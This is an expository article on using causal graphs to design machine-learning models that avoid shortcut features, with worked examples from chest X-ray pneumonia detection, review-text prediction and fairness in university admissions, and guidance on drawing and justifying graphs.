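# Causal graphs as a design tool for machine learning models: using knowledge of the task to block spurious paths

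## Causal graphs and spurious paths

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, without cycles, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists use these graphs mainly to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. Since about 2010, machine-learning researchers have also applied causal ideas to predictors. The designer draws a graph of how the training data came about, looks for paths that link an irrelevant feature to the variable being predicted, and trains the model not to rely on those paths.

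In supervised prediction, a designer collects examples, each consisting of an input X (an image, a text, a row of a table) and a label Y (such as a diagnosis), and a training procedure adjusts the model until it makes few errors on them. To test the model, the designer sets aside a random part of the data before training and counts the model's errors on that part afterward. This test is reliable as long as future cases resemble the collected ones. Often they do not, for example because a hospital buys new scanners or a product goes on sale in another country. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

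Many models fail under distribution shift because they have learned a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance once the positions varied, because it had learned to classify by position and ignore shape. Nothing in the training set favoured shape, since position also separated the two classes, as did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. More images with the same layout would not have helped, because they would not have shown that a star remains a star wherever it is.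 A causal graph is one way to write down such knowledge about the task.

### Hospitals and pneumonia

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical case that later papers often cite. The team trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on images from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (guessing gives 0.5). A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on held-out images from those sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the two-hospital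 data.

The drop in Indiana could have other explanations. The patients there were all outpatients, curators had labelled their images by a different method, and only 39 of them showed pneumonia. A second experiment is more informative because Zech and colleagues resampled the two training sources so that only the split of pneumonia between them varied. With 5% pneumonia at each, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The network did better on the training hospitals and worse in Indiana when the hospital was more predictive of the diagnosis, though the small Indiana sample leaves wide margins of error on the Indiana scores.

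A network identifies the hospital partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping out the token would not solve the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Newer models show some signs of the same problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. Simple classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and reports, scored 0.840 on X-rays with a drain and 0.812 on those without. An older network that they cite had scored 0.940 and 0.770. The newer gap is small, and the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images labelled drain-free that the team inspected, three contained a drain. *RoentMod*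 (2025) reports that when software added a single disease to X-rays that had shown none, every diagnostic model tested also changed its predicted probabilities for other diseases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since lung diseases resemble one another and occur together, but it is harder to see why fluid in the lungs should alter the prediction for a hernia.

### Arrows, paths and three patterns

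In a causal graph, each variable is a node. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. A node's descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forward.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows an effect of any size, including none. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2015), the manual of a widely used drawing program, makes this point. Judea Pearl also made it when he set out the modern theory in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), where he described a diagram's substantive assumptions as "negative causal assertions", expressed by its missing links. Critics of a graph should therefore start by looking for arrows that ought to be there.

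Any node in the middle of a path has its two arrows arranged in one of three ways.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third, as in smoking → tar in the lungs → cancer. Smoking and cancer are associated, but if smoking affects cancer only through tar, the association vanishes among people with the same amount of tar.

A fork has a common cause in the middle. Smokers are more likely to carry matches and more likely to develop lung cancer, so the graph is matches ← smoking → cancer. Carrying matches predicts cancer without causing it, but no longer predicts it among people with the same smoking habits. Confounding is an association that comes from a common cause.

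A collider is a variable on a path where two arrows meet. Unlike the middle variable of a chain or fork, it blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it opens the path. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one came up tails. Before the report, learning how one coin landed gives no information about the other. After it, each coin has a two-in-three chance of being tails, and learning that the first is heads makes the second certain to be tails. Conditioning on the common effect has made its causes dependent. Sample selection creates the same kind of association in datasets when inclusion depends on both variables.

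### The d-separation rule

The three patterns combine into a single rule for reading independence off a graph of any size. Take two variables and a set S of variables whose values are known. S blocks a path between the two if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in S;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

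If a set of variables S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent once S is known. If some path stays open, they may be dependent.

A simplified version of the pneumonia problem shows the rule at work. The label Y is pneumonia. The X-ray X shows two things, a lung opacity X* (a cloudy patch) and a hospital's marker V. Let H be the hospital. The arrows are as follows:

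- H → Y, because hospitals admit different mixes of patients;
- H → V, because each hospital uses its own marker;
- Y → X*, because pneumonia clouds the lung;
- X* → X and V → X, because both appear in the picture.

Are the opacity and the marker independent? Two paths join them.

1. The path X* ← Y ← H → V has a chain at Y and a fork at H. With nothing known it is open, so opacities and markers go together in the pooled data.
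2. The path X* → X ← V has a collider at X. With nothing known it is closed.
3. Now let Y be known. That blocks the path through the hospital and leaves the collider closed, so X* and V are independent given Y.
4. Suppose finally that an archive keeps only images that pass a quality check, and that the result of the check depends on the image. The result is a descendant of X, every archived image has the same known value for it, and the collider path opens. Opacity and marker may then be dependent even among patients with the same diagnosis.

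Applying the same procedure to Y and V gives one open path, Y ← H → V. Knowing the hospital would close this path, so within a single hospital in this model, the marker gives no information about who is ill.

Step 3 assumes there is no arrow from H to X*, which means that a pneumonia patient is equally likely to show an opacity at any hospital. This assumption might fail if one hospital admits sicker patients, and many of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. If the graph included the arrow, knowing Y would no longer make the opacity and the marker independent.

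### Observing a variable and setting it

Most patients whose X-rays carry the marker of a high-pneumonia hospital are ill, but adding that marker to everyone's X-ray would make nobody ill. The first case is described by P(Y | V = v), the probability of the label Y among cases where V happens to equal v. The second is described by P(Y | do(V = v)), the probability of Y if someone set V to v in every case. Pearl defines the do operation by treating each variable as the output of an equation whose inputs are its direct causes. Setting V replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged, which deletes the arrows into V on the graph. Deleting H → V removes the only open path between marker and pneumonia, so P(Y | do(V = v)) equals P(Y).

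*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the same distinction with storks. The number of storks can help predict the human birth rate, but breeding more storks would not raise it.

A model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays can rely on an opacity, a cloudy patch on the image, because pneumonia causes it by a mechanism that should be much the same in the next hospital. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A different standard would allow only features that would change the label if someone set them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) comes close to this standard when it says that prediction concerns P(Y | X) while intelligence requires P(Y | do(X)). But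 painting an opacity onto an X-ray would not give the patient pneumonia, so if X is the opacity and Y is pneumonia, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y), and a diagnostic model held to this standard would have no features left to use.

The opacity is the genuine signal, the part of the input that a durable mechanism ties to the label. The marker is a nuisance attribute, a factor that should not affect the prediction. The route Y ← H → V → X is a spurious path, a link between an input feature and the label that the designer does not want the model to use. A spurious path can also be a chain of causes and effects with no fork, such as collapsed lung → chest drain → image. A designer may still want to block this chain, because a tool for finding collapsed lungs has to work on patients who have not been treated yet.

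### The X-ray example in numbers

Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, the opacity X* agrees with the label Y in 80% of cases, and the marker V agrees with Y in 90% of training cases. The marker's rate could come from two hospitals of equal size, one where 90% of the X-rayed patients have pneumonia and one where 10% do. Each rate is the same for sick and healthy patients, and X* and V are independent given Y, as the graph implies.

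The two features conflict when, for example, an image shows an opacity but carries the marker of the low-pneumonia hospital. Either the marker is right and the opacity is misleading, with weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the opacity is right and the marker is misleading, with weight 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the marker is right is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The same holds for the opposite conflict. When the two features agree, the odds that both are right rather than both wrong are 0.72 to 0.02.

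The most accurate predictor on the training distribution therefore always gives the answer that V indicates. The opacity changes only its confidence, which is about 97% when the features agree and 69% when they do not. The predictor's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.18 = 90%, the same as it would be without any information from the lungs.

| Where the model is used | V agrees with Y | Accuracy of the best training-set predictor | Accuracy using X* alone |
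|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals like those in training | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Hospitals where the marker is uninformative | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Hospitals where the association is reversed | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The last column stays constant because the shift changes which patients go where but leaves the arrow Y → X* unchanged. On data like the training data, the model in that column is ten points less accurate than the one that follows the marker. The marker-following model is right exactly as often as the marker is, so the two models break even at 80% agreement between V and Y. If agreement will be higher than that wherever the model is used, ignoring V is a mistake. A random held-out sample can't show whether it will be, because the sample has the same mix of hospitals as the training set, and the marker-following model will always score higher on it. Someone who knows how the hospitals differ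 and whether those differences will last has to decide.

Researchers have built laboratory versions of this set-up. In Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST test, a model must sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The researchers deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases. Its colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) uses a similar design with real X-rays. The NIH supplied 90% of the pneumonia cases in one training set and 80% in the other, and a medical centre in Guangzhou supplied the rest. The test set reverses the proportions.

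### From treatment effects to predictors

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first path diagrams in the 1920s, for linear equations. In the 1990s, Pearl extended them to nonlinear relationships and used them to work out the effects of interventions, which is still their main use. In his opening example, farmers fumigate their soil against eelworms. They choose which plots to treat based on how bad the worms were the year before, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated plots is misleading. The graph shows which measurements would remove the confounding and yields a formula for the effect of fumigation on the oat crop. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes this tradition as the study of the consequences of interventions, which requires assumptions that go beyond association.

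Bernhard Schölkopf's group took the step towards prediction. In his retrospective, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf dates the interest to 2009 or 2010 and recalls the observation that many classifiers work backwards, from effects to causes. In a 2012 paper, he and his colleagues called this anti-causal prediction, as opposed to causal prediction, which goes from causes to effects. Reading a handwritten digit is anti-causal because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Diagnosing pneumonia from an opacity is also anti-causal because the disease causes the opacity.

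The direction matters under the paper's assumption that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how common each value of the cause is, and that one can change without the other. If X causes Y, a shift in the inputs should leave P(Y | X) unchanged. If Y causes X, P(X | Y) is the stable part, and a change in how common the disease is will change P(Y | X), which one can recompute with Bayes' rule. The paper considered only a single cause and a single effect with no hidden common cause. The hospital in the X-ray example is such a common cause, and handling it takes a graph with more than two variables.

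Designing a predictor and estimating a treatment effect have different goals. The analyst of the oat fields wants to know the effect of fumigation, which nobody can observe directly because the same plot cannot be both treated and untreated. The designer of a diagnostic model wants few errors at hospitals that contributed no data, and can eventually count those errors. The two also treat paths differently. An analyst who wants a total effect keeps the paths that lead forwards from treatment to outcome and blocks the confounding ones. A designer may keep a path that runs against the arrows, from opacity back to disease, if its mechanism is durable. The analyst blocks a path by measuring a variable such as H and comparing cases with the same value of it. The designer has to build the block into the model, because the model will receive X-rays from hospitals that were not in its training data.

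## Drawing the graph and marking the paths to block

The X-ray graph in the previous section had only five variables, and it came ready-made. A designer with a new task starts from a dataset and some knowledge of how people collected it. Most written advice on turning such knowledge into a graph comes from health research, where the aim is usually to estimate an effect. Together with the machine-learning papers on prediction, it yields a procedure of seven steps:

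1. Fix the target, the moment of prediction and the places of use.
2. List the variables, including those that nobody recorded.
3. Decide whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.
4. For each nuisance attribute, say how it comes to be associated with the label, if it is.
5. Mark the mechanisms that may change.
6. Mark the paths that the model may use.
7. Write down a reason for every absent arrow.

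Step 6 is a decision about what the model is for, and the other steps are claims about how the data arise. The order is not strict, since arguing about one arrow often reveals a variable missing from the list.

### Target, variables and direction

"Pneumonia" is too vague to be a target, because it could mean either the disease as confirmed by later tests or a radiologist's opinion on the day of the X-ray. The moment of prediction matters because it determines what information the model can legitimately use. A detector of collapsed lungs for untreated patients cannot rely on chest drains, but a tool for sorting an old archive may use them. Choosing where the model will be used involves a trade-off. If it has to work in any hospital, the designer must treat more mechanisms as liable to change, which leaves fewer usable paths and lowers accuracy at the hospital where it was developed. A model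 built for one hospital can keep those paths, but it has no protection against changes in those mechanisms if someone installs it elsewhere.

Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, reviewed eleven guides for health researchers. All seven that set out specific steps also start by defining the exposure and the outcome precisely. Researchers often skip this step. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, found that only 48 (21%) of 234 health articles that used causal graphs stated which effect was being estimated.

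A common rule for listing variables is to include anything that affects at least two variables already on the list, even if the dataset has no column for it. For example, if an archive had removed the hospital's name from its X-rays, a designer who listed only the recorded columns would see that markers go with pneumonia but couldn't show in the graph that the hospital affects both. Poppe and colleagues also recommend considering nodes for how cases got into the data and for measurement error, although only three of the eleven guides explain how to add nodes for selection and only one explains how to add them for measurement error.

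Long lists of variables produce large graphs, which people misread. On first reading, Tennant and colleagues themselves miscounted the nodes or arrows in 56 of 144 published graphs, more often in the bigger ones. One remedy is to merge variables with similar arrows into a single node. De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025), in *Building causal models in pain research*, put age, education, profession, country of origin and several other variables into one node called "Demographic factors". Merging is reasonable when the whole group needs the same treatment. It would not suit a predictor that is allowed to use a person's age but not their country of origin.

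The designer can settle the direction between input and label by asking how the label was made and what already existed at that point. Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray is anti-causal if the label is the disease. But if the recorded label is a radiologist's reading of the image, the image causes the label. The designer can accept the reading as the target, which makes the task causal and matches the labels used in training, or keep the disease as the target and add a separate node for the reading. The second option makes the graph larger, but shows that anything that influences radiologists, such as a hospital's reporting habits, also affects the training labels.

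### Two kinds of review

Listing variables is hardest when the input is a text or an image. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) works through two text examples that look alike but have different graphs.

In the first example, a shop wants to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get (the label Y) from its text (the input X). The task is causal, because readers vote after reading the text. The nuisance attribute V is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the model's prediction, which the designer does not want.

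A full graph would need nodes for topic, writing quality, tone and everything else in the text that might matter to readers. Veitch and colleagues call this "a herculean task" and avoid it by dividing the text according to its causal relations alone:

- a part that sentiment does not affect but that may affect the votes, such as the topic, if people choose their topic regardless of whether they liked the product;
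- a part that sentiment may affect but that does not affect the votes, such as the choice of adjectives, if readers ignore it;
- a part that sentiment affects and that does affect the votes, such as the amount of detail, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more useful review.

The designer only has to draw the arrows between V, Y and these parts. They do not have to say which words belong to which part, or even what the parts mean.

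The graph now shows two paths between sentiment and votes. One is a chain, sentiment → detail → votes. The other is a fork, sentiment ← product type → votes, which arises if books tend to get favourable reviews and people who buy books are also quicker to click "helpful". Because of the fork, a model will learn to use adjectives that no reader cares about, since they reveal the sentiment and sentiment is evidence of the product type.

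The second example is predicting the star rating of a film review from its text. Y is the rating and V is the film's genre. The task is anti-causal because the reviewer writes the text to express an opinion they already hold. The arrows run from both rating and genre into the text. The symptom is that replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", who is known for romances, changes the predicted rating.

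Genre and rating can be associated through confounding, if fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than horror fans do. They can also be associated through sample selection. If the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will look like a well-rated genre. Conditioning on text that depends on both genre and rating can also create an association. For example, if Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, his name is a collider between genre and rating, so among reviews that mention him, knowing the genre helps to predict the rating.

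So the mixed part of the text lies in the middle of a chain in the shop example and is a collider in the film example. Both tasks take a review and return a score, so a designer who skipped step 3 might treat them identically, but they call for different conditions on the model, as the next section explains. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are restrictive and that it is not obvious how to extend them to more complicated tasks such as question answering.

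### How an attribute comes to go with the label

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort nuisance attributes by four possible relations to the label. The table gives an example of each, two from their paper and two from the reviews above.

| Relation between V and Y | In the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
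| Independent | No open path between V and Y | The year of a satellite image, when the label is the use of the land |
| The label causes the attribute | Y → V | Negation words, when the label is whether one sentence contradicts another and annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label |
| Confounded | V ← common cause → Y | A product review's sentiment and its helpful votes, through the type of product |
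| Tied by sample selection | V → inclusion ← Y | A film's genre and its rating, when the data include only films with many reviews |

In their main set-up, the genuine signal X* causes the label, while X* and the attributes together produce the input. Once the designer specifies how each attribute relates to the label, d-separation gives the independence conditions that X* must satisfy, which the training procedure needs. Kaur and colleagues conclude that for tasks that fit this template, designers can specify the type of each relation without drawing the full graph. For example, someone who knows that annotators wrote their sentences to specification can classify the relation between negation words and the label without a theory of how people choose words.

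Data can help with only part of this classification. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. Data can distinguish the other three relations only if every attribute is recorded, all those associated with the label are of one type, and X* has the same distribution in every environment (every hospital, say). The designer then looks at cases with the same value of V. If the label is independent of the environment among these cases, the relation is sample selection. If it is not, but the input is independent of the environment among cases that share both V and Y, the label causes the attribute. Otherwise, the two are confounded. If X* may vary between environments, for instance because one hospital treats more women than another, these tests no longer separate the three types and a person has to identify the type.

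People can disagree about that answer. Kaur and colleagues classify the region of a satellite image as confounded with land use, because some combinations of region and land use were easier to collect and are over-represented. They rule out selection because nobody chose images by their label. But if the ease of collection depended on both region and land use, then so did inclusion in the dataset, which is sample selection. They also call posture confounded in a diagnostic dataset where patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill. One could equally argue that people lie down because they are ill, which would make posture an effect of the label.

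An attribute's relation to the label can also differ between datasets. Kaur and colleagues treat the hospital as independent of the label in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for detecting tumours, where hospitals differ in how they stain slides and capture images. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. A designer who carried the assumption of independence over from the first dataset to the second would miss the spurious path that the network relied on.

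All four relations assume that the attribute does not affect the label. The shop example breaks this assumption because sentiment affects the amount of detail, and detail affects the votes. Such a chain needs its own arrow in the graph, and at step 6 the designer decides how to treat it.

### Mechanisms that may change

The designer next asks which arrows represent processes that could differ between the training data and the places where the model will be used. In the X-ray graph, these include the way hospitals attract patients and the choice of markers. A new scanner would change a different process, the one that turns the state of the lung into an image.

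By default, Veitch and colleagues hold every causal relation fixed and let only the associations from confounding and selection vary. For example, books might be rare in the training data and common later, or a model trained on frequently reviewed films might have to rate all films. They hold the causal relations fixed because, they reason, an author's sentiment causes the text wherever the text appears. This default is convenient, but it rules out changes in the causal relations themselves. Doctors may stop inserting drains for small lung collapses, which would weaken the arrow from disease to drain.

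Marking too few mechanisms leaves the model exposed to shifts that nobody planned for, but marking too many can exclude every useful input, because the model can't rely on a mechanism that may change in any way. Records of past changes are probably the best guide to which ones to mark. If three hospitals have replaced their scanners in the past ten years, the scanner belongs on the list. A later section uses selection diagrams, which attach an extra node to each marked mechanism.

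### Choosing which paths the model may use

A designer may block a path because they expect its association not to last, as with the hospital's marker, and later data can prove that expectation wrong. A designer may also block a path whose association will last, because using it would be unfair or would defeat the tool's purpose. That decision cannot be refuted with more data. Two designers can agree on every arrow and probability and still mark different paths, as the makers of the drain-blind detector and the archive tool would.

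Veitch and colleagues likewise write of their reviews that whether an association is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst". In the chain sentiment → detail → votes, designers who want to show customers the most useful reviews should let the model count detail, even when it results from sentiment. Designers who worry about burying critical reviews might block the chain, because enthusiastic customers write at greater length. However, Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor whose output never responds to sentiment must also ignore the part of the text that sentiment affects, even if that part is informative everywhere.

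Fairness researchers have examined this choice most closely because the attributes they study, such as gender and race, affect much of the information a model is given about a person.

### University admissions

The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had a higher admission rate than women overall, but in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) found little sign of bias against women within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. In a graph, gender V can affect the admission decision Y directly, V → Y, or through the choice of department D, V → D → Y. The department is a mediator, a variable in the middle of a chain from cause to effect.

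An invented example shows how much the second path matters. Suppose that men and women are equally qualified, but 80% of men apply to engineering and 20% to English, while 20% of women apply to engineering and 80% to English. Engineering admits 60% of its male applicants, and English admits 30%. Each department's admission rate for women is five percentage points lower than its rate for men.

- The overall rate for men is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.
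- For women it is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 25% = 31%.
- If the departments treated women like men, and women kept their choice of department, their rate would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%.

The direct path accounts for 5 points of the 23-point gap, and the path through the department accounts for the other 18. Everyone in this debate would block the direct path in a model trained on these decisions. The model may reproduce the other 18 points only if the path through the department is legitimate.

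In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the strictest answer. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different, along with everything the attribute affects. If a woman would have applied to engineering had she been a man, she must get the same prediction she would have got as a man applying to engineering. One way to meet this definition is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, which excludes the department.

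Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the designer declare some variables "resolving", meaning that the designer accepts the protected attribute's influence on them as non-discriminatory. A directed path from gender to the decision counts as discrimination unless it passes through a resolving variable. If the department is resolving, the 18 points can remain. They also describe proxies, which are variables through which no influence of the protected attribute is acceptable. An applicant's first name is an obvious candidate.

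In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2018) judges whole paths as fair or unfair. A decision is fair if the person would have received the same one had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. For a woman who applied to English, the designer infers her individual circumstances from her record, changes her gender only on the arrow into the decision, keeps her department the same, and computes the result. In the invented figures, this raises the women's average from 31% to 36%. Judging paths works better than judging variables when one variable carries both acceptable and unacceptable influence, but it requires a model of each arrow as well as the graph.

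People disagree about whether the path through the department is legitimate. Those who accept it can say that applicants chose where to apply and that departments with few places have to reject more people. A model that ignored the department would also predict badly, since the number of places affects an applicant's chances. Those who reject the path doubt that the choices were free. Chiappa and Isaac (2018), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, point out that the path may be unfair if cultural pressure steers women towards certain departments, or if a college lowers admission rates in the departments that women prefer. All of these explanations give the same arrows and can produce the same numbers. Whether the path is legitimate also seems to depend on whose conduct is being judged. An audit of the English department's admissions staff can take the choice of department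 as given, while an audit of the whole university has less reason to, because the university decides how many places each department gets.

The same disagreement arises over test scores. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, sort the features of a law-school admissions dataset by hand, asking whether replacing each one would be likely to change the label. They keep the admission test and the grade average as causal, and mark gender and race as spurious. Kusner and colleagues, who also use law-school data, draw arrows from race and sex to both the test and the grades, so their fair predictor cannot use the raw scores without adjustment. The sorting question also has a weakness here. If past admissions discriminated against women, changing an applicant's gender would have changed the label, so gender would count as causal. The designers suppress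 gender because they object to its influence, which is a good reason, but it does not follow from the sorting question.

The
 meaning of "had she been a man" is unclear. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi, 2022) describes the nature and timing of the imagined change as central difficulties. Changing the name on a finished application form would affect only how the admissions staff perceive the applicant, while a change at birth could affect schooling, grades and choice of department. Until the designer settles the timing, they cannot say which variables are downstream of gender.

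Deleting the attribute from the data is also not enough to mark a path as blocked. *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) gives an example with two university courses. Motivation affects a student's result in both, and the professor of the first course discriminates against one gender. The aim is to predict who passes the second course, where nobody discriminates. The graph is gender → first result ← motivation → second result. The first result is a collider, so among students with the same first result, those who faced discrimination are on average more motivated. A model with access to gender can correct for this. If the designer removes gender but keeps the first result, the model will underrate those students. Cohausz and colleagues therefore advise either removing both variables or keeping both and monitoring the model's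 results for each gender.

If nobody has measured motivation, a graph learned from the remaining data will be more misleading, because it will show an arrow directly from gender to the second result, as if gender itself made students pass. An expert who saw only that graph might block the arrow and introduce a bias that the outcome does not have. In *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Cohausz and colleagues (2025) extend the classification by discussing how context changes the judgment of a given structure, and they stress the need to include the people affected.

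### Reasons for the absent arrows

A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one, so the written justification should concentrate on the missing arrows. Tennant and colleagues recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables unless there is theory or evidence against it. The median graph in their review had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so a graph of that size has 37 missing arrows to justify.

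Of the eleven guides that Poppe and colleagues reviewed, six recommend adding arrows one at a time wherever theory or logic suggests an effect, and two recommend connecting every pair of variables and then removing implausible arrows. Removing arrows is safer if the designer overlooks a pair, because the graph then keeps an unnecessary arrow instead of unintentionally claiming that there is no effect.

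Adding arrows out of caution can make a graph less useful for prediction, though. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, and even one extra arrow can remove a useful condition, as the arrow from hospital to opacity would in the X-ray example. The training methods in later sections enforce independence, so the designer needs to leave out some arrows, and those omissions need to be correct.

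Time order is often the easiest reason to find for leaving out an arrow, because an effect cannot precede its cause. Cohausz and colleagues use it to sort the variables in fairness problems into three tiers. Nothing else in the dataset affects a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, the target affects nothing, and all other variables lie in between. This rule excludes many arrows at once and suits a decision such as university admission, which comes after everything in the application. It would be wrong for anti-causal tasks such as the film reviews, where it would forbid the arrow from the rating to the text.

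### Building graphs from literature and experts

When time order does not settle an arrow, the designer can turn to published studies. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the most explicit protocol for this, in three stages.

1. Mapping turns the conclusions of each study into a graph. The reviewer draws an arrow from the supposed cause to the outcome, adds arrows from every control variable to both, and connects the controls to one another.
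2. Translation tests each arrow in both directions. Could the cause have come first? Is the effect plausible? Does any theory support it? The reviewer then imagines everyone in the study having one value of the cause, and then everyone having another, and asks whether the outcome would differ on average.
3. Integration merges the surviving arrows from all the studies into one graph and combines variables that are nearly the same.

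The reviewers record each decision in a log that they publish with the graph. Ferguson and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary study of whether parents' past drinking affects their adolescent children's drinking. The study controls for the adolescents' sex and their use of other substances, so during mapping the reviewers draw both as causes of the parents' drinking. During translation they remove those arrows, because a child's sex does not affect the parents' past drinking, and the children's substance use came later and could be a result of it. Neither variable is a confounder, and controlling for substance use would hide part of the effect being studied.

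The protocol takes a lot of work, and Poppe and colleagues warn that it quickly becomes infeasible on topics with a large literature, but shortcuts can undermine it. *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* (2025) applies the protocol to programmes that help people stop smoking. Two reviewers independently extracted the arrows from relationships that the original studies had found statistically significant. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and a graph built from significant results then leaves out the arrow, which amounts to claiming that no effect exists.

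Experts are the other main source, but none of the eleven guides explains how to consult them, so recent projects have worked out their own methods. De Paepe and colleagues, who were studying whether mental abilities such as planning affect the course of chronic pain, made one graph from the literature, one from eight researchers and one from seven people with chronic pain, and then reconciled the three. The researchers first had half a day of training in causal graphs. In the workshops, participants wrote down possible common causes individually before discussing them as a group. The researchers then drew every arrow that pointed forward in time, debated which to remove, and kept those they were unsure about. The patients worked in a separate session so that they could speak freely, but two hours was too short for them to put their factors in time order, so the organisers did it for them.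 In *Central venous catheter infections* (2025), the team instead drafted a graph from the literature and earlier work, revised it in interviews of about 45 minutes with doctors and nurses, and then held a workshop on the result.

The wording of the questions matters. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) distinguishes asking whether A directly influences B from asking whether A lies anywhere upstream of B. Smoking is upstream of lung cancer even if it acts only through tar, so someone who answers the second question when asked the first will add an arrow that does not belong. Answers about what is upstream are still useful for ordering the variables. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a plain verbal account may be enough to identify the variables people have in mind, but establishing how those variables connect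 may require a more formal method. Eliciting connections from a list works comparatively well, and the review reports a conjecture that this is because a list forces people to consider every possible connection. But *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) calls it infeasible to ask an expert about every arrow even in a graph of moderate size. For cases where experts disagree or do not know, *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that looks only for the direct causes of the outcome. Under assumptions about hidden common causes, this is enough to show whether a protected attribute is one of them.

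### What published graphs leave out

Surveys suggest that few teams document their graphs this carefully. Of the 234 articles from 1999 to 2017 in the review by Tennant and colleagues, 144 (62%) made a graph available, and about half named the variables to adjust for according to their graph. Among the available graphs, 37% included an unrecorded variable and 6% cited evidence for any arrow. No article reported checking its graph against the data. The sample over-represents users of the DAGitty program, so these figures do not describe health research as a whole.

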